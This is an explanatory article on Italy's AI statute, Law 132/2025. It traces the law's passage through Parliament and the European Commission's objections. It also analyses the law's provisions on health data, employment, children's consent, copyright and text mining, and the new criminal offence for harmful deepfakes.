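# Italy's Law 132/2025 on artificial intelligence: contents and legislative passage

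## From the government's bill of April 2024 to final approval in September 2025

Law 132/2025 is Italy's national statute on artificial intelligence. Parliament gave it final approval on 17 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 October. Its 28 articles, in six chapters, set general principles for AI and add rules for particular fields such as health care, work and the courts. They also name the national authorities, amend copyright and criminal law, authorise up to €1 billion of venture investment and leave much of the detail to government decrees. The law is subordinate to the EU's broader AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which applies directly in every member state. Much of the dispute over the Italian text concerned how much the AI Act had left for national law to regulate.

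### The AI Act and what it leaves to member states

The AI Act regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job candidates or judges use to research and apply the law. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and systems that generate text, images, sound or video. General-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, have separate rules. Few specific duties apply to most other AI software. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses.

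Because the Act is a regulation, it binds people and companies directly, without a national statute. Member states may not copy its provisions into their own laws. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Variola* (1973) that copying a regulation hides the European origin of its rules from those who must follow them.

Each member state must name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that check high-risk systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which oversees systems on the market. Each must also write its own penalty rules within the limits of the Act's Article 99. States can also decide a few matters of substance, including whether the police may use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places.

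### Two chambers and a delegation

Italy's Senate and Chamber of Deputies have equal legislative powers. A bill becomes law only when both have approved the same text, so an amendment in one house sends the bill back to the other. That house debates only the changes, then votes on the whole bill. The AI bill went through the Senate, the Chamber and then the Senate again.

A delegation is a clause that authorizes the government to legislate in Parliament's place. The constitution requires Parliament to set the subject, a deadline and the criteria the government must follow. The government then adopts a legislative decree, which has the force of law. Parliamentary committees give an opinion on the draft, but neither house votes on it. A bill that relies on delegations therefore settles less than its length suggests, and opposition senators complained about this up to final approval.

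### The government's text

The Council of Ministers, Italy's cabinet, approved the bill on 23 April 2024. It reached the Senate as bill no. 1146 on 20 May, one day before the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a Senate print, sets the government's 26 articles beside the version that two joint committees proposed in March 2025. Both versions begin with principles, then cover rules by sector, a national strategy and authorities, protection of users and of copyright, and new criminal provisions. The government's bill also required public bodies to carry out the law with their existing staff and money, except for an article on pilot projects at the foreign ministry.

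The prime minister's office asked the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's independent data protection authority, for an opinion on the bill. The Garante's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), dated 2 August, is favourable, subject to ten groups of conditions. The authority shared the bill's aims but warned that many of its provisions, being statements of principle, might overlap with the AI Act. It wanted one general clause requiring all AI-related use of personal data to comply with data protection law. It also wanted age checks to back up the rule on children's consent, and criteria in the delegation for authorising live biometric identification by the police, preferably with the Garante itself as the authorising body.

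Parliament adopted little of this. Article 4 gained a reference to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Italian privacy code, but no age checks. The committees added police use of AI to the subjects delegated to the government, in general terms and without mentioning biometric identification.

### The European Commission's objections

On 2 August 2024, Italy notified the European Commission of the bill. A 2015 EU directive requires member states to send the Commission draft technical rules, meaning national requirements for products or online services, and to wait at least three months before adopting them. As Burelli explains in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025), the Commission must issue a detailed opinion if it doubts that a draft complies with EU law. A state that ignores the opinion risks infringement proceedings before the Court of Justice.

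Italy had notified two provisions as technical rules: Article 5(1)(d), on where public suppliers keep data, and parts of Article 23, on marking AI-made content. The Commission sent its detailed opinion on 4 November. Burelli, a scholar of EU law in Milan, relied on a Chamber record and understood the formal objections to concern only those two articles. However, the Senate's EU affairs committee summarised the opinion point by point on 27 November. Its summary, reproduced in the Senate's print, covers nine articles, so the Commission had reviewed most of the bill's structure.

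In Article 5(1)(d), the government wanted the electronic platforms through which public bodies buy AI systems to favour suppliers that store and process "critical" data in data centres in Italy. The Commission asked Italy to clarify "critical" and to confine it to cases where national security is at stake. Burelli saw a second problem in the explicit preference for Italian sites, since it would put a company with servers in Lyon or Munich at a disadvantage in a market that is supposed to have no internal borders.

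The Senate changed "critical" to "strategic" and weakened "are favoured" to "may be favoured", but it also extended the preference to suppliers whose backup and recovery arrangements are in Italy. It did not limit the clause to national security. Several senators had proposed adding data centres elsewhere in the EU, which would have removed most of the difficulty, but the final text still refers only to national territory. Agrati (2025) concludes that a preference based on nationality remains and is unjustified, in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, a commentary written between the Chamber's vote and the Senate's final vote.

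Article 23 covered news and other informative content that AI had generated or altered to present false facts as real. Broadcasters and streaming services could carry such content only with a visible mark bearing the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, or with an audio announcement. The mark had to appear at the start and the end, and again after every advertising break. Manifestly creative or satirical works were exempt. Video-sharing platforms had to protect the public from such misleading content and let users declare that a video they uploaded contained AI-made material.

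Article 50 of the AI Act already regulates the marking of AI-made content, in looser terms. Providers must make AI output detectable as artificial, and those who publish certain kinds of it, such as deepfakes, must disclose that it is artificial. The Commission found that the Italian mark overlapped with these duties and went beyond them, and it could not see how the platform rules avoided the same overlap. The Senate deleted the whole article without replacing it, so the AI Act governs the marking of AI-made content in Italy.

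The remaining objections raise the harder question of whether a member state may restrict AI in a sector when the AI Act does not class the system as high-risk. According to the Senate's constitutional affairs committee, the government held that the bill accompanied the AI Act in areas that belong to domestic law. Burelli answers that the Act applies across all sectors, including those it does not treat in detail, and that a state cannot restrict uses the EU legislator chose to leave free.

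The Commission asked Italy to change several of the bill's sector rules by reducing what patients must be told about AI in their care, dropping limits on professionals' use of AI systems that are not high-risk, and loosening a rule that let courts use AI only for organising their work and for legal research.

Parliament kept the sector rules but adjusted them. It reduced the duty towards patients to a right to know that AI is in use. For courts, it replaced the list of permitted uses with a rule that every decision on law, facts and evidence belongs to the judge, although the Senate's justice committee had asked on 19 March 2025 for the stricter wording to be restored. The rule for professionals changed only slightly. The bill "allowed" AI only for supporting tasks, while in the new text its use is "aimed" only at such tasks. Agrati considers this more permissive, but it is hard to see what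 a lawyer or an architect may now do that the first version forbade.

### How the amendments changed the structure

The joint committees finished their text on 19 March 2025, and the Senate passed the bill the next day with 28 articles. The Senate had deleted Article 23 and added one article on personal data in health research, one containing a further delegation and one of final provisions.

Some of the most important amendments are among the shortest. Article 1(2) of the government's bill required the law to be interpreted in conformity with EU law, which any Italian court must do anyway. The new version names the AI Act, so where a provision of Law 132/2025 allows two readings, the one that fits the AI Act prevails. Article 2 had contained its own definitions of an AI system and an AI model, and its definition of a model was broader than the EU's. It now refers to the definitions in the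 AI Act. Agrati objects even to this, because referring readers to the AI Act "for matters not expressly provided for" may lead them to think that it applies only where Italian law is silent.

The Senate also inserted the clause that became Article 3(5), under which the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. This is probably the most useful sentence in the statute for a company that sells AI in Italy, since the company can cite it against any authority that tries to derive a new technical duty from the general principles. But the clause is hard to square with other parts of the law. Article 3 also calls for transparency, explainability and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, in terms that are not limited to high-risk systems, and later articles place duties on employers, doctors and professionals. One way to reconcile these provisions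 is to read Article 3(5) as protecting AI systems and their makers, while the duties of a doctor or an employer rest on health, labour or professional law. This distinction is not explicit in the text, and the courts may have to settle the question.

The government had asked for two delegations, one to adapt Italian law to the AI Act and one to deal with unlawful uses of AI. The Senate added a third, on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI systems. It also tightened the criteria for the delegation on unlawful uses. The government's draft allowed new crimes for any failure to adopt security measures, whereas the amended text requires a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety or to the security of the state. The Senate's EU affairs committee had suggested a three-month deadline for the decrees adapting Italian law, so that Italy could meet the AI Act's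 date of 2 August 2025, but Parliament kept the government's twelve months. The shorter deadline would also have missed that date, because the law was not in place until the autumn of 2025.

### The rule on Italian servers

The committees went against the general trend in one amendment to Article 6, which otherwise covers national security and defence. It required all AI systems intended for public use to run on servers in Italy, except those used abroad in military operations. The stated purpose was to protect the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data, but the requirement applied whatever data a system handled. The Senate approved it, although the Commission had objected four months earlier even to a preference for Italian data centres.

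Senator Basso of the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, later recalled that the Senate had argued over the obligation for hours. Basso's side wanted it to cover only strategic and sensitive data. Malan, a group leader in the majority, had defended the broader version and the senators' right to vote as they saw fit.

The Chamber of Deputies deleted the rule after three months and passed the bill on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which compares the two houses' texts, marks the paragraph as suppressed. The only remaining provision on data location is the optional preference in Article 5.

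The Chamber's other changes to the opening articles were small. It added robotics and small businesses to the aims of Article 5, and a provision to Article 3(4) that the use of AI must not expose democratic debate to unlawful interference, "by whomever caused". Senator Mazzella of the Five Star Movement, another opposition party, asked who would decide what counts as interference and who would police it. Article 3(4) does not specify an authority or a penalty.

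### The final debate

The bill returned to the Senate on 17 September 2025. Only the Chamber's changes were open to amendment, and the majority rejected every proposal, including a motion from Basso asking the government to consider keeping at least strategic data on Italian servers. The verbatim record, *Resoconto stenografico* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), shows that the rapporteur, Senator Rosa, was the only member of the majority to speak before the closing statements.

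Rosa presented the bill as a balance between the uses of AI and the rights of the people it affects. Senator Gelmini, speaking for a centrist group in the majority, called it a starting point that gave Italy a national strategy and a system of governance for the first time. She also credited the bill with a provision on watermarks, although the Senate had deleted that provision, Article 23, six months earlier. Senator Ronzulli of Forza Italia, one of the governing parties, said the Senate was writing the country's "digital constitution". Senator Germanà of the League, also in government, said Italy would have a framework able to converse with the AI Act without passively submitting to it. This overstates the law's independence, since it must be interpreted in line with the AI Act and provides that it creates no obligations of its own for AI systems.

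The opposition's main complaint was that the bill did too little. Senator Camusso of the Democratic Party cited CNEL, an advisory council on the economy and labour, as finding that only 4.7% of Italian firms with more than ten employees invest in AI, and blamed a lack of training, for which the bill set aside no money. Senator Lombardo of the centrist party Azione said that the law was outdated from the start, that businesses were waiting for the implementing decrees, not more principles, and that supervision belonged with independent authorities instead of government agencies. Senator Borghi of Italia Viva objected that the delegation let the government rewrite parts of the criminal code by decree, which would deprive the parliamentary debate of substance. Borghi also criticised the exclusion of the security services and the armed forces from the law.

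The two sides argued directly about money. Lombardo compared Italy's €1 billion with 200 billion in China, and Senator Nave of the Five Star Movement compared it with 100 billion in France. Ronzulli put the Chinese figure at 11 billion and said that Japan, with about twice Italy's economic output, had also invested one billion. Nobody gave a source, and the figures plainly did not measure the same thing.

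After the Chamber removed the server rule, Senator Magni of the Greens and Left Alliance taunted the coalition, which campaigns on national sovereignty, for giving up control of public data. The rule was hard to reconcile with the single market, but no speaker from the majority defended the deletion on that ground. Rosa only listed it among the Chamber's changes.

The Senate approved the bill by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. The law is dated 23 September 2025. The Official Gazette published it on 25 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

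### Was it the first?

Many accounts call Law 132/2025 the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU, and no earlier statute in a member state covered so many fields in which people use AI. Denmark's parliament had already passed a narrower act supplementing the AI Act in May 2025. The Danish act applied from 2 August, more than two months before the Italian law. It names the national authorities, gives them powers of inspection and provides for penalties. It has no chapters on hospitals, workplaces or courts, and does not cover copyright or create a deepfake offence.

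"Comprehensive" is more doubtful if it suggests a complete set of rules. Agrati describes a very slim text, with 28 articles to the AI Act's 113, that mostly states principles and lacks the technical and operational provisions expected of an implementing law. Burelli, writing before the amendments, thought that the parts of the bill she had examined would be superfluous even after Parliament corrected them, and that their purpose was political. That judgement fits the opening principles better than the criminal and copyright provisions, which do change Italian law. Agrati worries that officials may apply the Italian text first because it is closer to hand, even where it departs from the AI Act, and that only litigation would then correct this.

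In October 2025, Denmark's authorities already had their powers and penalties under the AI Act, while Italy had named its authorities but left their inspection powers and the fines to a decree due within a year.

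## In force from October 2025: health care, work and children's consent

The rules on health care, work and children's use of AI took effect on 10 October 2025 and did not depend on the government's decrees. In hospitals, public offices and courts, AI may assist, but a person makes the decision. Workers got the same protection only a year later, through a legislative decree. The rule on children instead concerns who may use AI at all.

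### The doctor decides

Article 7 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) treats AI as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and always leaves the decision to a doctor.

If a hospital uses software to mark possible tumours on chest scans, Article 7 allows a radiologist to judge that a flagged spot is an old scar and report the lungs as healthy, or to report a tumour that the software missed. The hospital may not let the software clear normal-looking scans alone, however accurate it is. The article leaves open whether a radiologist who approves hundreds of results a day without studying the images is still making a decision.

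Article 7 gives patients the right to know that the hospital uses AI. The bill would also have entitled them to information about the medical benefits and the logic behind the system's decisions, but Parliament removed that provision. Patients can still ask the doctor to explain a diagnosis under a 2017 law on informed consent, but Article 7 gives them no right to learn why the software flagged a particular finding. It also doesn't specify whether a notice in the waiting room is enough to inform them.

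Article 7 bars hospitals from using AI to select patients or limit their access to care by discriminatory criteria. Software that moved patients with suspicious scans up the waiting list would be sorting them by urgency, which is a medical criterion. But if the software missed tumours more often in women because its makers had trained it mostly on scans of men, women would wait longer even though nobody had chosen sex as a criterion. The article's wording may not cover this, and a patient would probably have to rely on general anti-discrimination law.

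Article 7 also requires reliable systems and data, with periodic checks and updates to reduce errors. It does not specify who is responsible for the checks.

Legislative Decree 179/2026, which adapts Italian law to the AI Act, has applied since 23 October 2026. For health workers, Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) highlights new controls, penalties and training, including changes to the continuing education programme (ECM). In December, the pharmacy owners' federation, Federfarma, sent its local associations a circular on their duties under the AI Act, the Italian law and the decree. According to Quotidiano Sanità's *IA in farmacia. Arriva il vademecum di Federfarma* (2026), Federfarma told them that the pharmacist remains central and AI is only a support tool. Article 13, on the professions in general, fits pharmacists better than Article 7, which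 reserves decisions to the medical profession.

### Reusing patients' data for research

Researchers normally need patients' consent to study their old records. If they cannot reach the patients without disproportionate effort, the privacy code lets them proceed with an ethics committee's approval and under safeguards that the Garante sets. Article 8 of the AI law opens a quicker route for research that builds medical AI. Suppose a public university hospital and a software company want to train a lung cancer model on 50,000 old scans:

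1. The partners check that they qualify. Public bodies, private non-profit bodies and IRCCS (hospitals with a special research status) all do. A company in the health sector qualifies only in a project with one of them, so this company could not use the route alone.
2. They check the purpose. The project must need the data to build AI for aims such as diagnosis, drug development or prostheses. The law declares such research to be of significant public interest, which is one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of health data without consent.
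3. The hospital removes direct identifiers, such as names and tax codes. It may then reuse the data without fresh consent, provided it informs patients. A general notice on its website is enough.
4. The partners notify the Garante. They describe their security measures, enclose a data protection impact assessment and name any contractors that will process the data.
5. They wait 30 days. If the Garante has not blocked the project by then, they may start. The Garante can still inspect the project, stop it or impose a fine later.

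Removing names does not make data anonymous, because a rare diagnosis combined with a birth year and a home town can be enough to identify somebody. The GDPR therefore continues to apply. Article 8 allows identifiers to be kept where knowing a patient's identity is unavoidable or necessary to protect their health.

The website notice is probably the weakest safeguard. Someone who had a scan eight years ago has little reason to visit the hospital's privacy page, and so little chance to object. Article 8 does not itself require an ethics committee's approval, which leaves the Garante as the main outside check. A project may go ahead if the Garante does not respond within 30 days, which is a short time to study an impact assessment, especially if many projects arrive at once.

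Researchers may also anonymise the data, replace identifiers with codes or generate synthetic records that imitate real ones, but they must first inform the people concerned. The law also allows such processing for research on athletes' movements and performance. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, may issue guidelines on anonymisation and synthetic data after consulting the Garante.

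Article 9 gave the health minister 120 days, until 7 February 2026, to issue a decree regulating the use of personal data in research through the simplest procedures the GDPR allows. The decree was also to cover special testing spaces for research. Article 8 does not require projects to wait for the decree.

### The AGENAS platform

Article 10 creates a national AI platform, mainly for care outside hospitals. AGENAS designs, builds, runs and owns it. The platform offers "non-binding" suggestions, in line with Article 7, to doctors in their daily practice and to other health professionals who look after a local population. It also helps the public use the services of the *Case della comunità*, Italy's neighbourhood health centres.

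The safeguards come earlier than in the research route. AGENAS must agree on the platform's services with the state and the regions. It must also assess the effects on privacy and obtain opinions from the health ministry, the Garante and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). It must complete these steps before it specifies which data the platform handles and how the platform protects them. Hospitals and other holders of data may send only what the services strictly need, and AGENAS becomes legally responsible for the data it collects and generates.

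Parliament gave AGENAS no new money for this work. Article 10 separately provides for ministerial decrees on AI tools that support the uses of the electronic health record, and on who may use those tools.

### What employers must tell workers

Article 11 first sets broad aims for employers, who are to use AI to improve working conditions, protect workers' health and raise productivity, in ways that are safe, reliable and transparent. Its one precise duty is to inform workers that AI is in use, "in the cases and in the manner" set out in Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997. The government added that article in 2022 to implement an EU directive on transparent working conditions.

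Sistema Ratio, a publisher for accountants and employers, describes the required notice as extensive. The employer must explain the system's purpose, how it works and which parts of the job it affects. The notice must also cover the data and main parameters behind the system, how its decisions can be corrected, its accuracy and its possible discriminatory effects. Trade union representatives receive the same information.

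The reference to Article 1-bis also narrows the duty, because since 2023 that article has covered only "fully" automated systems for decisions or monitoring. If a supermarket uses software to draft the weekly shifts and a manager approves them, the employer can argue that the system is not fully automated and that Article 11 therefore requires no notice. A worker could answer that Article 11 sets a general principle of transparency whenever an employer uses AI, but the employer's argument is based on the specific clause.

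Ryolo and Manfredini (2026), in *Uso di intelligenza artificiale e informativa a dipendenti e sindacato*, argue that AI strengthens employers' powers of direction and control, and that its complexity leaves workers knowing even less about how their employer makes decisions. But they add that Italian law offered several remedies before 2025. For example, the Workers' Statute of 1970 requires employers to get a union agreement or a permit from the labour inspectorate before installing equipment that can monitor staff remotely.

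Article 11 also forbids discrimination in the use of AI to organise and manage work. It lists sex, age, ethnic origin, religious belief, sexual orientation and political opinions, along with personal, social and economic conditions. It does not name disability or union membership, though "personal conditions" could include both. The article sets no penalty of its own, so workers must rely on existing employment and equality law.

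Article 12 sets up an observatory within the labour ministry on AI at work. It must define a strategy, monitor the effect on jobs, identify the sectors that AI affects most and promote training. The labour minister or a representative chairs it, the members are unpaid, and it has no budget of its own. A ministerial decree has since set out its functions and allowed it to use the facilities of INAPP, a public research institute on employment policy.

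The labour ministry also adopted guidelines on AI in the workplace by Decree 180 of 17 December 2025 (Ministero del Lavoro, 2025). They are meant to encourage informed use of AI while protecting workers' rights, and the ministry expects to revise them as the technology and the law change.

### Decisions about workers since October 2026

When Decree 179/2026 took effect, the transport workers' union FAST Confsal said that software was already assigning shifts, distributing workloads, reading data from vehicles and suggesting performance ratings, often in a legal grey area, according to Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026). The union argued that an algorithm may support a decision but not make it. The decree added that rule, which Article 11 does not contain.

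The government's draft in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) barred employers from hiring workers, changing their terms, disciplining them or dismissing them solely on the basis of automated processing. A person with the power to re-examine the system's assessment and depart from it had to make the final decision. A dismissal that broke the rule would be void. The explanatory report presented the ban as a continuation of Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people.

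Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026), from a finance site that labels its content as AI-generated, describes the final version, Article 41. This version appears stricter because it also covers performance reviews, does not let workers waive the protection by consenting, and voids other decisions that break the ban as well as dismissals. NT+ Lavoro, a legal news service, similarly reports in *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* that unlawful use of AI makes penalties against workers void.

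If a delivery company's software ranks its drivers and proposes to dismiss the slowest, a manager must weigh the case and be free to refuse. The driver may then ask for an understandable explanation, including what part the AI played and which main parameters counted. If the manager had no real power to refuse, the dismissal is void. Under Italian labour law, this normally means reinstatement with back pay, whatever the employer's size, while many other unlawful dismissals lead only to compensation. Proof will be difficult, because a manager's signature doesn't show whether they read the proposal before approving it.

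Job applicants received less protection, because the final text does not count searching for and selecting candidates as a hiring decision, even when it prevents someone from reaching the next stage. An employer with 400 applicants may therefore let software reject 350 before anyone reads a CV, without breaching Article 41. According to *Curriculum scartati dall'Intelligenza artificiale* (Cavalli, 2026), the government introduced this exclusion on 4 August 2026, using wording that a law firm had written on 24 July.

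The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the government's own account of the ban. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of the decisions that Article 22 restricts. A rejected applicant can still rely on Article 22 and complain to the Garante, but the Italian decree adds nothing to that protection.

Article 42 of the decree brings AI into the rules on workplace safety. Employers must include AI in their risk assessments if it affects how they organise work, the pace of production, the way people do their jobs or decisions that matter for safety. A warehouse whose software sets the number of items each worker must pick per hour would have to assess the risk of injury and stress. Employers must also train workers in the specific risks. *La legge sulla IA tra finalità, prevenzione e prova* (Squeglia, 2026) discusses the Italian law on safety at work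 alongside the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app.

The training duty partly addresses Senator Camusso's complaint about the lack of money for training. However, the duty falls on employers and covers the risks of AI more than the skills to use it.

### Professionals, officials and judges

Article 13 lets lawyers, architects and other professionals use AI for supporting tasks, as long as their own intellectual work prevails. The article does not explain how to measure this. If a lawyer spends an hour correcting a contract that AI drafted in a minute, counting words could give a different answer from counting time. The lawyer's judgement is a more sensible test than either, since that is what the client pays for. Professionals must also tell clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. Clients are entitled to more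 information than patients, who need only be told that AI is in use.

Under Article 14, a public official may use AI to help prepare a decision but remains solely responsible for it. Public bodies must let the people affected know how the AI works and keep its use traceable. They must also train their staff, again without extra funding.

Article 15 reserves decisions on law, facts and evidence for judges. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle administrative tasks. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, the ordinary courts also need the ministry's authorisation to test or use AI, which it gives after consulting ACN and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID).

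Simplifying work is hard to separate from assessing evidence. If a judge reads an AI summary of a long case file and the summary omits a witness, the judge still decides, but on incomplete facts. Article 15 does not require courts to disclose their use of AI to the parties, so the parties may never learn why the judge overlooked the witness.

### A 13-year-old opens a chatbot account

Under Article 4(4), children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI and to have their data processed as a result. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the data processing themselves, as long as the information about it is easy to find and understand.

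The age limit of 14 dates from 2018, when Italy set it as the age at which children can consent to the use of their data by online services. The GDPR sets that age at 16 but lets member states lower it to 13. The 2018 rule applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data, and not when it relies on, for example, its contract with the user. Article 4(4) of the new law makes no such distinction, and it requires consent to "access" as well as to data processing.

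If a 13-year-old signs up for a chatbot with her real date of birth, the company must stop the registration until a parent agrees. If she claims to be 15, Article 4(4) provides no way to check her age, since Parliament did not adopt the age checks that the Garante wanted. The GDPR helps a little by requiring companies that rely on a child's consent to process data to make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to verify that a parent has approved.

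The scope of the new consent to access is also uncertain. Article 4(4) refers to "artificial intelligence technologies", which could include a translation app or a search engine that summarises its results. A parent can hardly approve each of these, so courts may limit the rule to services in which AI is the main feature. A provider could also argue that a separate duty to obtain consent to access conflicts with Article 3(5), under which the law creates no new obligations for AI systems.

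Article 4(4) sets no penalty of its own. For breaches of the GDPR's rule on children's consent, the Garante can impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Garante was already enforcing the GDPR against chatbots before the Italian law existed. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for violations that included inadequate age checks.

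## In force from October 2025: copyright and the deepfake offence

Most of the rules on hospitals, workplaces and children set no penalty of their own. Articles 25 and 26 have more force because they amend the 1941 copyright law and the criminal code.

### Who counts as the author

Article 25 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* specifies that copyright protects works of the "human" intellect. These include works made with the help of AI tools, if they result from the author's intellectual work. This mostly confirms earlier law, because the EU's Court of Justice already required a work to reflect its author's free and creative choices.

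If someone types "a lighthouse at dusk" into an image generator and keeps the first picture, nobody owns copyright in it. Copyright protects only the way a person expresses an idea, and here the user supplied the idea while the composition, colours and light all came from the software. A poster company can therefore print and sell the picture without permission.

If a journalist asks a chatbot for a draft about a flood, then reorders it, adds her own interviews and rewrites most of the sentences, she has a much stronger claim to copyright, because the article as a whole results from her intellectual work. But a rival might still be free to copy any paragraphs she left unchanged.

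It is harder to classify an illustrator who refines a prompt 200 times, picks one image and repaints the background. Article 25 does not specify whether writing prompts is intellectual work or how much a person must contribute. Italy's Court of Cassation gave some guidance in 2023, in a dispute over a digital flower that the broadcaster RAI had used as scenery for the Sanremo song festival. The court observed that using software does not rule out copyright, but that judges may need to establish how much of the artist's creative work the software had taken over.

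The government's draft of April 2024, written before the bill reached the Senate, would have required a human contribution that was "creative, significant and demonstrable". Dropping "creative" and "demonstrable" probably changes little, because copyright requires creativity anyway and authors may have to prove their contribution in court. But without "significant", a small creative contribution may be enough.

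In *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary on the law's criminal provisions, Picotti objects to calling AI a "tool" because these systems work with some autonomy. A court that agreed might look more closely at what the person did than it would if they had used a camera or a word processor.

### Copying works to train AI

Developers copy huge numbers of works to train AI models, and copyright law normally requires permission for each copy. In 2021 Italy introduced two exceptions for text and data mining to implement a 2019 EU directive. Both require lawful access to the material, for example through a subscription or on a page open to everyone.

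Article 70-ter of the copyright law covers scientific research by universities, research institutes, libraries, museums and similar bodies. Publishers cannot exclude it by contract. Researchers must store their copies securely and may keep them to check their results later.

Article 70-quater lets anyone, including companies, mine text and data for any purpose unless the rightholders have expressly reserved their rights. Users may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.

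Article 25 of the AI law adds Article 70-septies, which allows mining through AI models and systems, "including generative" ones, under the conditions of these two exceptions. Authors could previously argue that the exceptions were meant for statistical analysis, not for systems that produce competing articles. The new wording weakens that argument in Italian courts, although the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the directive covers.

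The final version of Article 70-septies refers to lawful access and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, neither of which was mentioned in the April 2024 draft. The reference to lawful access only repeats a condition of the existing exceptions. The reference to the convention could help rightholders, because the convention does not allow exceptions that conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. For example, a newspaper might rely on it if readers used AI summaries instead of visiting its site.

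### A newspaper that has reserved its rights

Suppose an AI company copies articles from a newspaper's website to train a language model. The company is not a research body, so it must rely on Article 70-quater. It has lawful access to the free pages, but not to subscribers' pages if it gets around the paywall. The company could have copied the free pages without paying if the newspaper had not reserved its rights. But the newspaper has reserved them in the file that gives instructions to web crawlers, so the company needs a licence. A university could still copy the free pages for its own research.

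Article 70-quater does not specify the form of the reservation. The directive refers to machine-readable means for online content, so a newspaper that relies on a sentence in its terms of use risks a dispute over whether the company's software had to recognise it. A reservation also comes too late for articles the company has already lawfully copied and used in training.

Article 26 makes it a crime to copy or extract text or data in breach of the two exceptions. The penalty under Article 171 of the copyright law is a fine of €51 to €2,065, which Picotti calls laughable given the interests at stake. If a court treated the copying of the 300,000 articles as one offence, the maximum fine would be less than one cent per article. The prosecutor would also have to prove intent, so an engineer who overlooked the reservation would not be guilty.

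The newspaper would do better to sue for damages and an order to stop the copying. Large developers also risk larger fines under the AI Act than under the Italian law. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Rightholders commonly object that an opt-out leaves the work to them, because they must learn about the rule, express the reservation correctly and discover copying that they cannot see. Italy could not have required developers to ask first, since the directive obliges every member state to provide the general exception. A small publisher still has to find out for itself whether a company has ignored its opt-out.

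Newspaper articles are full of personal data, so mining them raises privacy questions that a copyright licence does not settle. Picotti finds no clear legal basis for mining such data and notes that the Garante declared similar practices unlawful in 2022 and 2023. The AI law's provisions on reusing personal data cover only health care and research.

### The deepfake offence

Article 26 also adds Article 612-quater to the criminal code, directly after the 2019 offence of sharing intimate images without consent. The new article punishes the spreading of harmful deepfakes with one to five years in prison.

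The deepfake offence requires that somebody suffered unjust harm. The offender must have intended the harm, which in Italian law includes knowingly accepting that it would happen. Picotti argues for a broad reading in which humiliation or a damaged reputation is enough, even without financial loss. The harm must also be unlawful in itself, which leaves room for legitimate criticism.

The offender must also have given, published or otherwise spread the material without the consent of the person harmed. Sending it to one other person can be enough. The person harmed will usually be the one in the image, but Picotti sees a wider right not to be deceived or put at a disadvantage by AI. On this view, a restaurant owner might be able to complain about a fake video of rats in the kitchen. One version in the April 2024 draft expressly covered images of "people or things", while the final text mentions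 neither.

The images, video or voices must have been falsified or altered with an AI system, as the AI Act defines the term. Altering a real recording counts and, according to Picotti, so does generating a new one. Someone who pastes a face onto a body by hand in an ordinary photo editor does not commit this offence, however convincing the result, but may be guilty of defamation. Article 612-quater also does not cover invented written quotations.

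Finally, the result must be able to deceive people into thinking it is genuine. Picotti would judge this by whether the finished image or recording could fool people of ordinary discernment in its audience, not by how advanced the software is.

Prosecution normally requires a complaint from the victim, who has three months to file it. Prosecutors can act without one in three situations:

- the deepfake is connected with a crime that they can prosecute on their own initiative, such as some cases of extortion or stalking;
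- the victim is legally incapable because of age or illness;
- the target is a public authority, because of the functions it performs.

Picotti finds the last case odd in a chapter on crimes against the person, because an authority may be an institution. It is unclear whether an individual official must also have suffered harm.

The April 2024 draft contained two versions of the offence. The first applied to anyone who shared a deepfake in order to hurt someone, and carried six months to three years in prison, or one to five years if unjust harm resulted. The second always required unjust harm but did not mention consent. The final text requires both harm and lack of consent, but does not require that the offender meant to hurt the victim. This makes it harder for defendants to use the defence that they were only joking, but they cannot be convicted without proof of harm.

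Picotti thinks Italy may have to amend its deepfake law, because Article 612-quater applies only once the harm has happened. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, sexual deepfakes that are *likely* to cause serious harm.

### A group chat, a parody and an unshared image

The offence may not cover a deepfake whose maker says it is fake. Suppose a 16-year-old uses an app to turn a classmate's holiday photo into a realistic nude and posts it in a group chat. He has used AI and shared the result without her consent, and her humiliation is unjust harm. But if he tells the group that the picture is fake, his lawyer can argue that the offence does not apply because the picture could not deceive anyone, even though the classmate may be just as humiliated. The outcome could depend on whether the court considers only the group's members or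 also people they might forward the picture to.

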